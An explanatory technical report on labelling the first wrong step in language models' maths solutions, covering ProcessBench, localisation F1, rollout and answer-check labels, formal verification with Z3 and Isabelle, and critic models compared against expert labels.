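# Weak labels for training and independent expert labels for testing in first-error localisation

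## What is being labelled, and what makes a label weak?

First-error localisation is the task of finding the earliest wrong step in a step-by-step solution, or reporting that there is none. The solutions usually come from language models. A model that does the task well can show a human reader where a solution goes wrong, and it can supply a training signal for the models that write the solutions. Training such a model takes many solutions with the errors already marked. People who can mark errors in hard mathematics are scarce and expensive, so researchers get many of their training labels from programs and other models. Some of these labels are wrong, often in systematic ways, and how much that matters depends on whether the labels are used for training or testing.

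A step-by-step solution is a text divided into steps, each of which continues the argument from the problem and the earlier steps. In mathematics, steps are usually separated by blank lines. This division is crude because some models leave a blank line after every equation and others write long paragraphs. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of first-error localisation with 3,400 solutions, used a language model to re-divide every solution so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning.

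This report refers to three tools for judging solutions. A *final-answer check* automatically compares a solution's final answer with a reference answer and returns one verdict for the whole solution. A *critic* is a language model that judges a solution's steps. Zheng and colleagues prompted general chat models to review a solution paragraph by paragraph and return a number. A *process reward model*, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step for correctness. The predicted first error is the first step whose PRM score falls below a chosen threshold.

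### The task, and one solution in detail

Zheng and colleagues define the task as taking a problem P and a solution with steps s₀, …, sₙ₋₁, and outputting an index i from the set {−1, 0, …, n−1}. An output of −1 means that every step is correct. Any other output i means that the earliest error occurs at step sᵢ. Steps are numbered from 0, so "step 2" is the third step.

The position of the first error can also be written as a sequence of labels, which helps explain how PRMs and critics can take the same test. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) label each prefix, meaning the problem together with all steps up to a given point. A prefix gets 0 if it contains no error and 1 otherwise. Adding steps cannot remove an error, so the labels can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. For a four-step solution, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 carries the same information as the index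 2, counting from 0.

One ProcessBench item asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote this solution:

- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 and gets cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2 tries to bring the angle into the allowed range. It states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and concludes that cos 208° = cos(−28°).
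- Step 3 uses the fact that cosine is an even function to turn cos(−28°) into cos 28°.

Steps 0 and 1 are correct. The identity in step 2 is missing a minus sign and should be cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The false identity gives n = 28, but cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 568° is about −0.88. The right answer is 152, since cos 568° = cos 208° = cos 152°. The label for this item is 2. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues ran as a critic, also returned 2, after trying the identity on θ = 30° and finding that the two sides had opposite signs. A final-answer check also rejects this solution, but it doesn't identify which step is wrong.

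### Why the first error is the target

Step 3 is hard to label. The equation cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true on its own, but in this solution it carries a wrong value towards a wrong answer. Whether to mark the step right or wrong depends on how one defines a correct step, which mathematical skill doesn't settle. Jia and colleagues call the correctness of individual steps after an error "ill-defined".

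Research groups have handled such steps differently. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first major mistake, then marked that step and everything after it as incorrect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, deleted all steps after the first bad one from their training data. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, keeps the later steps. It counts a step as correct if it coherently restates the current position, and as incorrect if it uses the earlier mistake to advance the argument. These rules would treat step 3 of the cosine solution differently, but none would change the verdict on step 2, which is the main reason for making the first error the target.

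Labelling effort is another reason. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step. Their PRM800K dataset holds 800,000 human step labels. They point out that when there is no easy final answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake. Recording its position adds little work, and the labeller can stop there.

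Annotators could instead label the step most responsible for the wrong answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) rejected that option in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of physics solutions, because it requires a further, less reliable judgement about which step mattered most downstream. There would also be no such step to label when the final answer is right.

Labelling only the first error leaves a second, unrelated mistake at step 7 unrecorded. Labels that can never switch back to 0 also fit badly with solutions in which a mistake is later corrected, and Jia and colleagues set such solutions aside in their main treatment. The first error is not always obvious either. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress that a mistake can enter a solution before the step at which a reader can notice it.

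### Localisation F1

Zheng and colleagues score a model with two accuracies. The first, a, is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the exact index of the first error. The second, c, is the share of fully correct solutions for which it returns −1. Localisation F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on two separate groups of solutions, so it doesn't depend on how many of each the test contains. The name can mislead readers who know F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

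Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and tested it on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, which has 207 flawed solutions and 193 correct ones. The PRM found the first wrong step in 53.1% of the flawed solutions and passed 95.3% of the correct ones. The harmonic mean of these two percentages is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2. This is lower than their ordinary average, 74.2, because the harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number.

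A model that returns −1 for everything passes every correct solution, so c = 100, and locates no errors, so a = 0. The product in the numerator is 0, and so is the F1. Its plain accuracy would be 193 out of 400, or 48%. Real models come close to this behaviour. On the part of ProcessBench drawn from olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 99.1% of the correct solutions and located 2.1% of the errors, for an F1 of 4.1. Rejecting nearly all the correct solutions also gives a low F1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.4% of the errors on the same problems but passed only 1.5% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 2.8.

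The score gives no credit for a near miss, so naming step 3 in the cosine solution counts the same as reporting no error. The same F1 can also describe very different models. The PRM above, which scores 68.2, misses almost half of the errors but rarely reports one in an error-free solution. A model that scored 68.2% on both groups would have the same F1 but would report errors in nearly a third of the error-free solutions. The two accuracies therefore need to appear next to the F1.

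### Weak labels and expert labels

The word "weak" comes from machine learning more broadly. *Data Programming* (2016) describes weak supervision as training on noisy labels from several sources that may overlap, such as short programs that each label part of the data. The hope is that "larger volume may compensate for the lower label quality" (*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, 2021). Here, a *weak label* comes from an automatic process known to err and stands in for an expert's judgement. An *expert label* comes from a qualified person who inspected the solution.

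Both definitions concern how a label was produced, and neither guarantees that a particular label is correct. Many weak labels are right, and some expert labels are wrong. ProcessBench kept a solution only when three experts agreed on it, yet Zheng and colleagues warn that some error locations may be inaccurate, especially on the hardest problems. Human labels in general can be much less accurate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a figure of about 20% wrong labels in PRM800K. The case for expert labels rests mainly on their errors having different causes from those in weak labels, since a tired mathematician and an answer-matching program will probably not fail on the same solutions.

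A labelling process can also be accurate for one question and weak for another. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning and not just a correct answer, a right answer reached through a flawed step counts as a false positive, however well the answer checker works. Inferring step labels from answers introduces further errors.

*Rollout labels* can be wrong even when every answer comparison behind them is accurate. A rollout is a completion of a partial solution, sampled from a model to see whether it reaches the right answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts from each step and, in one version of their labels, counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. Suppose one of eight rollouts from step 2 of the cosine solution noticed the false identity, corrected it and arrived at 152. Step 2 would then be labelled "correct" despite containing the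 false identity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that rollouts estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is right.

A critic reads the step itself, so its labels don't rely on that inference. They are still weak, because the critic can be wrong about the mathematics.

### Three uses of a label

How much error is tolerable in a label depends on what the label is for. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes the usual split of labelled data into a training set that the model learns from, a development set that people use to choose between designs, and an evaluation set that should predict performance in real use.

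Training can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi give the arithmetic for a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0. If it wrongly accepts a share p of the incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a share q of the correct ones, at random, a correct response receives 1 − q on average and an incorrect one receives p. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. With p and q both at 20%, the gap is 0.6, so correct responses still receive a higher average reward than incorrect ones.

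Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones, because the model can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) injected both kinds of error into a verifier. Random errors delayed training but left final performance similar. When the verifier wrongly accepted responses that contained a particular trigger, training stalled or collapsed, depending on the trigger. These experiments rewarded models for answers, not for locating errors, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If the labels always mark the step after the true error, a model trained on them will learn to pick that later step.

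**Choosing between versions** requires a correct ranking, but the scores can be inaccurate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that version A is right 70% of the time and version B 75%, and that an automatic judge accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. The judge's scores are then 69% for A and 72.5% for B, which are both too low but still rank B first. If the judge instead accepts 40% of A's wrong outputs, perhaps because it favours A's writing style, A's score rises to 75% and the worse version ranks first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for the judge's errors may not hold equally well for both models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that, in practice, raw model judgements can rank models in a different order from human preferences.

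**Confirming a claim** tolerates the least label error. An error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't affect a choice between models, but it does undermine a claim that a model reaches a certain F1. The data must also have played no part in forming the claim, however good the labels are. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) says that in confirmatory research, researchers fix the hypotheses and the analysis before the study starts, often with newly collected data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, applies a similar rule to test sets. If failures on a set shaped the training data, or if the developers used the set to pick a version, the set measures a selected model and is not an independent test.

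ProcessBench contains a small example of this. Two of the PRMs tested by Zheng and colleagues output raw scores, which need a threshold, so the team chose the one that gave the best F1 on the grade-school problems. This left only the other three parts of the benchmark as a test for those two models. Zheng and colleagues also report results with the best threshold for each part, which raises the larger model's F1 on the olympiad problems from 22.9 to 27.1. Both figures are based on the same expert labels, so the 4.2-point gain comes entirely from using the olympiad labels to choose the threshold.

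Researchers sometimes check evaluation labels more carefully than training labels. Uesato and colleagues had a second person label only a fifth of the solutions they collected for training, and dropped annotators who agreed poorly with others, which left 1,560 labelled solutions. They added duplicate labels for the 162 solutions in their validation set and personally reviewed the disagreements.

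## What can symbolic checks say about where a solution went wrong?

A final-answer check evaluates a solution only as a whole. To locate an error at a particular step, researchers either sample many continuations from each step and check their final answers, or use a program to test the steps directly. Sampling relies on the answer check at every step, so the first concern is how reliable that check is.

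### Comparing final answers

A typical answer checker extracts the answer from the solution, usually from a box the model has drawn around it, tidies the notation and compares the result with a reference answer. The comparison often has several stages. One checker tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) looks for identical text, then for numerical values that match within a small tolerance, and finally uses SymPy, a computer algebra program, to test whether the expressions are equal. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open coding model, describes a more elaborate checker that expands both answers into sets of equivalent expressions and accepts the answer if the sets overlap. A second checker runs alongside it, and the answer passes if either accepts it.

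These programs mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker marked a model's answer to a probability problem wrong because the model wrote 0.028672 and the reference answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. On 500 competition problems, that checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. Computer algebra software such as SymPy can also reject correct answers, because it first has to parse the notation. In one case from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in, where the reference also set the imaginary unit i in a different typeface.

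*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four mathematical datasets. They also accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones.

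In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), two language models re-examined 226,000 responses that one popular checker had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The checker had rejected them mainly because the answers contained ordinary words or differed in formatting or notation. This 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the 14% missed in Huang and colleagues' tests is a share of the correct ones. The share of rejections matters more for first-error labelling, because anyone who treats every rejected solution as flawed will search for an error in many solutions that may not have one.

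Xin tested four checkers on reference answers rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to get it rejected. These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary use, because real models don't produce the variants equally often. Xin also found that the checker with the numerical tolerance accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its tolerance was one part in ten thousand, so it treated 10,001 as equal to 10,000.

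A language model can compare answers more flexibly, but it makes other mistakes. On the same 500 competition problems, a model used as the checker made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. Zheng and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check final answers for ProcessBench, but only to balance the sample before experts read the solutions. The team discarded a solution if its final answer was wrong according to the reference but the experts found no error in the solution. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad problems.

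### Right answers with wrong steps

Even a perfect check of the final answer would miss many errors. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, written by twelve open models. Experts then looked for the first error in each solution and found one in many of those with right answers.

| Problems | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
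|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Across the four sets, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers had a wrong step. A labeller who gave −1 to every solution with a right answer would be wrong about 31% of the time overall, and slightly more than half the time on Omni-MATH. The rate rose with difficulty for all the models, and none was much worse than the rest. But these were open models from 2024, and the experts discarded the roughly 30% of solutions they couldn't agree on, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer models.

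Reasoning models trained with rewards for right answers show the same gap. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems that have a definite answer. The models got 117 right (80.1%). Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in only 58 solutions (39.7% of the total and 49.6% of those with right answers). On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 answers were right, but none had sound reasoning.

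Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a large training dataset, contain flaws. But their own table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning, which would leave 42.3% flawed.

Some of these errors are failures to justify a claim. Guo and colleagues count a solution as unsound if it assumes that a pattern found in a few examples continues. ProcessBench likewise counts a missing condition or justification as an error. Counting only false statements would give fewer errors in the same solutions. If a guessed pattern is true, checking the answer won't reveal the missing proof.

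### From an answer to a step label

*Math-Shepherd*, an early automatic labelling method, used rollouts to get step labels from answer checks. As Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe it, the method samples K rollouts from step t and gives the step the score

cₜ = (number of rollouts from step t that reach the right answer) / K

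A *soft label* is the score cₜ itself. A *hard label* marks the step correct if cₜ is at least some threshold τ, and wrong otherwise. The first step marked wrong becomes the first error. Math-Shepherd used the most lenient threshold, τ = 1/K, so a single successful rollout was enough to mark a step correct. The argument for this threshold is that if a model can reach the right answer from a partial solution even once, that partial solution was probably correct so far.

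Labelling every step this way takes a lot of computation. A 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 128 completions, each followed by an answer check. Luo and colleagues reduced this number with *OmegaPRM*, which uses binary search. It takes a solution whose final answer is wrong and runs rollouts from the middle. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until it has narrowed the error down to one step. For 16 steps, this takes four rounds, or 32 completions. The number of completions grows logarithmically with the number of steps, rather than linearly.

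Luo and colleagues illustrate the search with a solution whose first four steps scored 0.25, so the error had to come later. The first six steps scored 0.5, and adding the seventh lowered the score to 0, so the search identified the seventh step (index 6 when counting from 0) as the first error. They used the method to collect more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

The binary search assumes that rollouts produce no false positives or false negatives. A single mistake can send it into the wrong half of the solution, and it never goes back to the half it has ruled out.

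### How often one success in eight misleads

Suppose a step is wrong, but the model completing the solution corrects the mistake 10% of the time. Each rollout then fails with probability 0.9, so all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In the other 57% of cases, at least one rollout succeeds and the wrong step gets the label "correct".

Suppose a step is sound, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 20% of the time. There is then a 0.8⁸ chance, about 17%, that all eight rollouts fail and the sound step is labelled "wrong".

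Changing the threshold or the number of rollouts changes the balance between these mistakes:

| Successes needed to count as correct | Wrong step passes | Sound step fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 8 | 57% | 17% |
| At least 2 of 8 | 19% | 50% |
| At least 1 of 32 | 97% | 0.1% |
| At least 5 of 32 | 21% | 20% |

With the one-success rule, running more rollouts makes the labels for wrong steps worse, because the model gets more chances to repair the mistake. More rollouts help if the threshold lies between the two success rates, as in the last row, but choosing such a threshold requires knowing the success rates, which are 10% and 20% here. A model might repair a wrong step 60% of the time on an easy problem and succeed from a sound step only 5% of the time on a hard one, so no single threshold would work for both.

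Small labelling errors on individual steps also add up when the goal is an exact index. Suppose a four-step solution has its first error at step 2, and rollouts succeed 20% of the time from steps 0 and 1 and 10% of the time from step 2. With eight rollouts per step and the one-success rule, the label is right only if steps 0 and 1 pass and step 2 fails, which has a probability of 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.43, or about 30%. The label is too early about 31% of the time and too late about 39% of the time.

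This calculation treats rollouts as independent, which is optimistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which answer-checking failures on eight rollouts for the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. If the checker can't parse an answer's format, it may reject all eight correct rollouts from step 0, and the label then places the error at the solution's first step.

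### Future success and present correctness

Whether a step is correct depends on the problem and the steps before it, but a rollout score also depends on the model that completes the solution. The same step may get a different score if a stronger model completes the solution.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares hard rollout labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K. The two sets of labels agreed on 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models didn't do better. Rollouts from a general model with 32 billion parameters gave 63.1% agreement, against 65.5% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion. This fits the repair problem, since a more capable model can more often reach the right answer after a wrong step. PRM800K also contains wrong labels, which may explain part of the disagreement.

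PRMs trained on rollout labels can pick up the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues describe a solution that needs the prime factors of 10101 but wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. A PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, the same PRM scored a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10 at only 40.3.

### Two repairs from 2026

Xie and colleagues still use rollouts but try to remove misleading ones. They use a language model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If so, the rollout no longer counts as a success for that step. In the cosine example from the previous section, a rollout that corrected the false identity and reached 152° would not count as evidence that step 2 was right.

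This filter can't do much for sound steps with failed rollouts, because a later failure doesn't show whether the earlier step was sound. For those, Xie and colleagues rely on repeated training. They train a PRM on the filtered labels, use it to score the training steps, and replace a step's label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. Then training starts again. They do this three times, allowing a smaller difference each time.

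On ProcessBench, average localisation F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the filter, and to 57.4 after the repeated training. The labels themselves improved much less. With the same 7-billion-parameter judge, their agreement with PRM800K was only 67% to 69% after filtering, so a PRM can apparently learn a lot from labels that are often wrong.

Both parts of the repair have drawbacks. The filter uses a critic, so the labels no longer come from answer checks alone. The repeated training assumes that when the PRM's prediction strongly conflicts with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. If the PRM has learned a systematic mistake from its training data, the repeated training could spread that mistake to correct labels.

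Jia and colleagues drop rollouts altogether. They train a PRM using only the verdict on each solution's final answer and let it work out which steps to blame. Their starting point is that a solution is wrong if any of its prefixes is wrong. The PRM gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing an error, and a formula combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

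The weights wₜ add up to 1. Prefixes that look more likely to contain an error get more weight, and α controls how much more. For example, if the four prefixes of a solution have probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the combined probability is about 0.65 with α = 1 and about 0.89 with α = 0.2. As α approaches 0, the combined probability approaches the largest value, 0.9. Training pushes it towards 1 when the final answer is wrong and towards 0 when the answer is right.

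The weighted sum gives every prefix some influence on the result. Jia and colleagues also tried taking the largest probability, but the last prefix contains the entire solution, so the PRM learned to score only that prefix well and gave useless scores to the others.

The PRM's training labels don't mark where errors occur, so it has to learn this by comparing solutions. A correct opening also appears in solutions that reach the right answer, and training on those lowers the error probability the PRM gives that opening. It learns to give higher error probabilities to prefixes found mainly in failed solutions. Jia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough α, the true prefix labels are the unique optimum of this training problem. The proof assumes that correct prefixes don't occur too disproportionately in failed solutions. If a sound approach to a hard problem almost always ends in failure,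 the training data contains little evidence that the approach was sound.

With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the method reached an average localisation F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. PRMs trained from the same base model scored 27.8 with Math-Shepherd's labelling and 30.8 with OmegaPRM's. The closest competitor, PQM, which learns to rank steps, scored 38.1. However, Jia and colleagues chose α = 1 by testing 20 values on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which is included in the average. Over the other three parts, their method averages 37.3 and PQM 36.2, which reduces its lead from 2.1 points to 1.1. It still leads the two rollout methods by a wide margin.

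The method also depends on right answers coming from correct solutions. In ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset, more than half of the right answers came from flawed solutions, and the method's F1 was 19.9, below PQM's 24.5. Jia and colleagues also derived whole-solution labels from the human step labels in PRM800K, so a solution with a right answer but a wrong step counted as flawed. With the best α, training on these labels came close to training on the step labels. A reliable label for the whole solution may therefore be more useful than one would expect, given that it doesn't locate the error, but final-answer checks don't provide such a label on hard problems.

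### Checking the steps themselves

A program can sometimes test a step without being given the final answer. The system in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) extracts mathematical claims from a model's reasoning and passes them to SymPy while the model is still writing. For a claim with variables, SymPy substitutes sample values and compares the two sides. The result is "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and only "fails" interrupts the model.

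A numerical check would catch the false identity in the cosine solution, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), at most test values. At θ = 90°, though, both sides are 0, so the check would miss the error. A result of "holds" therefore means only that the values agreed, and doesn't prove the claim. The check also can't test a step that contains no formula, such as a claim that there are only two cases to consider.

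Choosing what to check can matter more than the checker's accuracy. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system that split problems into parts and verified them with SymPy. The verifier passed all 42 of its own tests, but the full system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. The result depended mostly on how the model divided up the problems. This small test measured problem solving rather than error location, but a step checker faces the same difficulty when it has to turn prose into claims.

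Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoid extracting claims from prose. Their method, *FoVer*, has models write solutions in a formal language from the start, so that a program can test each step. They illustrate the idea with a small logic problem. The premises are A → B ("if A then B"), B → C and A, and the task is to decide whether C follows. It does. Suppose a model gives this argument:

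- Step 0: from A → B and A, conclude B.
- Step 1: from B and A → B, conclude C.

To test a step, the program checks whether its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. Step 0 infers B from A → B and A. B can't be false if both premises are true, so the step is valid. Step 1 infers C from A → B and B. C can be false even if both premises are true, so the step is invalid and is the first error. The model should have used B → C. C is nevertheless true, so a final-answer check would have accepted the solution.

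Kamoi and colleagues used two programs to make training labels. Z3, an automatic solver, checked steps in formal logic problems, and Isabelle, a proof assistant, checked steps in proofs about grade-school word problems. Isabelle normally stops at the first failure, so to check every step, the researchers ran it once for each one. In each run, they replaced the justification of all the other steps with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a step without proof. Each step is therefore checked on the assumption that the others are correct. A step after an error can be labelled correct, but the first step labelled wrong is still the first error.

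The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half from each program, and half of the steps are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues trained PRMs on it and tested them on ProcessBench, whose solutions are in ordinary prose. Training on formal steps helped the PRMs judge informal ones. Average AUROC rose from 75.9 to 85.8 for a PRM based on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 67.4 to 77.3 for one based on Llama 3.1 8B.

However, AUROC measures something easier than localisation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, expressed here as a percentage. It needs no threshold, and the two steps can come from different solutions. Kamoi and colleagues included no steps after the first error, because ProcessBench does not label them. To find the first error, a PRM must score every earlier step above a fixed threshold and the wrong step below it. To pass a correct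 solution, it must score every step above the threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much AUROC and localisation F1 can differ. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong steps follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the AUROC is 85.8. A threshold that passes 95% of correct steps then catches about 45% of wrong ones. If scoring mistakes on different steps are independent, every step of a correct nine-step solution passes 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time, and an error at step 4 is located exactly 0.95⁴ × 0.45 = 37% of the time. The localisation F1 for such solutions would be about 46. FoVer's actual F1 depends on the real distribution of scores, so this figure doesn't estimate it, but the calculation shows why AUROC and F1 can't be compared.

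### What formal language leaves out

FoVer's labels cover only the kinds of reasoning that its programs could handle. Kamoi and colleagues limited the word problems to grade-school difficulty to keep the process simple. In the logic problems, they removed cases that relied on temporary assumptions, including proofs by contradiction. They also discarded solutions with invalid syntax, which removed any real errors in those solutions from the data. One of their examples fails because the model wrote × for multiplication, which a human reader would accept but Isabelle doesn't.

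Formal rules can also be stricter than mathematicians. Isabelle rejects a step if the proof method named in it fails, even if the claim is true. PRMs may learn some of this strictness. One ProcessBench-style problem asks for an integer x with 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. A solution rounds 5.444… to 5.44, which doesn't affect the answer, 5. The untrained model gave the rounding step a score of 1.00, and the FoVer-trained model gave it 0.68.

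The most serious loss occurs when the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. Gupta and Joshi make this point about Lean, another proof assistant, which certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement but doesn't check that the statement matches what its writer intended. They cite a system that translates answers into formal language before proving them. Every answer it accepted had passed a formal proof check, but only 84.5% were correct.

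An example from FoVer's training data shows how this can move a first-error label. In the problem, Simon's age in 2022 works out to 57, so he was 45 in 2010. A language model translated the problem into Isabelle and defined Simon's age in 2010 as his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes him more than two thousand years old. The solution copies this expression in one step, and Isabelle accepts the step because it matches the definition. In the next step, the solution replaces the expression in brackets with 83, and Isabelle marks that step wrong. The label is accurate for the formal problem, and a PRM can learn from the arithmetic error. An expert reading the solution against the original question would have marked the earlier step, where the solution copied the expression.

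## How do critic models label steps, and when does agreement between labellers help?

Critic models can label steps without a formal translation or rollouts, but they make their own mathematical mistakes. Researchers have tried to reduce these mistakes by asking the same critic many times, comparing its labels with rollout labels, and showing it the right answer.

### From a prompt to a label

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, publish the full prompt they used to make training labels with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The prompt gives the problem and the solution, with a numbered tag around each paragraph. The critic must analyse the paragraphs in order, recalculating or otherwise checking each one, and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". If it finds an error, it must explain it, suggest a correction and stop.

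Anyone using the critic's output has to infer the index of the first error from the last paragraph analysed, because the critic doesn't state it. In the prompt's example, the third of five paragraphs contains an error, so the output has three analyses followed by "Incorrect". The tags are numbered from 1, but ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so this error is at step 2 in ProcessBench. A script that copied the tag numbers unchanged into a dataset with ProcessBench's numbering would place every error one step too late.

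Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, ask their critic for a verdict on every step, with no partial credit. Their prompt includes a worked example in which a student calculates how much to invest now, at 7% interest compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 in five years. The fourth step gives 1.0175²⁰ as about 1.4191 instead of about 1.4148, so the example marks it incorrect and continues to the fifth. The fifth step adds a separate mistake, since dividing 60,000 by 1.4191 gives about 42,280, not the student's 42,354. Checking every step can reveal such second mistakes, though a first-error label uses only the first "incorrect" verdict.

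A critic that stops at the first error can still read the later steps, because the whole solution is in its prompt. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the later steps matter for a model that judges one step at a time. Without them, the model located the first error in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. With them, it named the wrong step in only 15.7%. The improvement came largely from exploratory steps that look wrong on their own but turn out to be useful later. Reading ahead could also lead the critic to excuse a real mistake because a later step corrects it, much as a successful rollout can hide a mistake.

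### Critics against expert labels

ProcessBench measures how well a critic's labels match those of experts. In the 2024 tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o had an average localisation F1 of 61.9, with 79.2 on grade-school problems and 53.5 on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, it located 45.2% of the errors and reported an error in about a third of the correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 87.9 and scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH.

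Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, ran newer models on ProcessBench, some of them with extended reasoning both off and on.

| Critic | Year of test | Localisation F1 | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2024 | 61.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 61.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2024 | – | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | – | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2026 | 54.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | 65.9 | 76.5 |
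| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2026 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 2026 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

The highest score is still o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024, which also tops the comparison in *GPRM*, from November 2026. This doesn't mean critics have got worse, because the set-ups differ, and that alone can move a score by several points. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight samples, and 52.6 when Sun and colleagues averaged three separate runs. Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026, so 87.9 is not an upper limit for critics.

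Sun and colleagues also examined which way critics err on their own benchmark, LSR-Ben, which has 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems with first errors marked by people. In flawed solutions, the four best critics named a step before the true first error 28.6% of the time and passed over the true error 26.6% of the time. For the four best PRMs, the figures were 22.7% and 52.7%. GPT-5.5 flagged a step too early in 41.7% of the flawed solutions, so training labels from it would often mark correct steps as wrong. All the models did worse on LSR-Ben than on mathematics. Without extended reasoning, Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 63.8 on LSR-Ben, about 20 points below its ProcessBench score.

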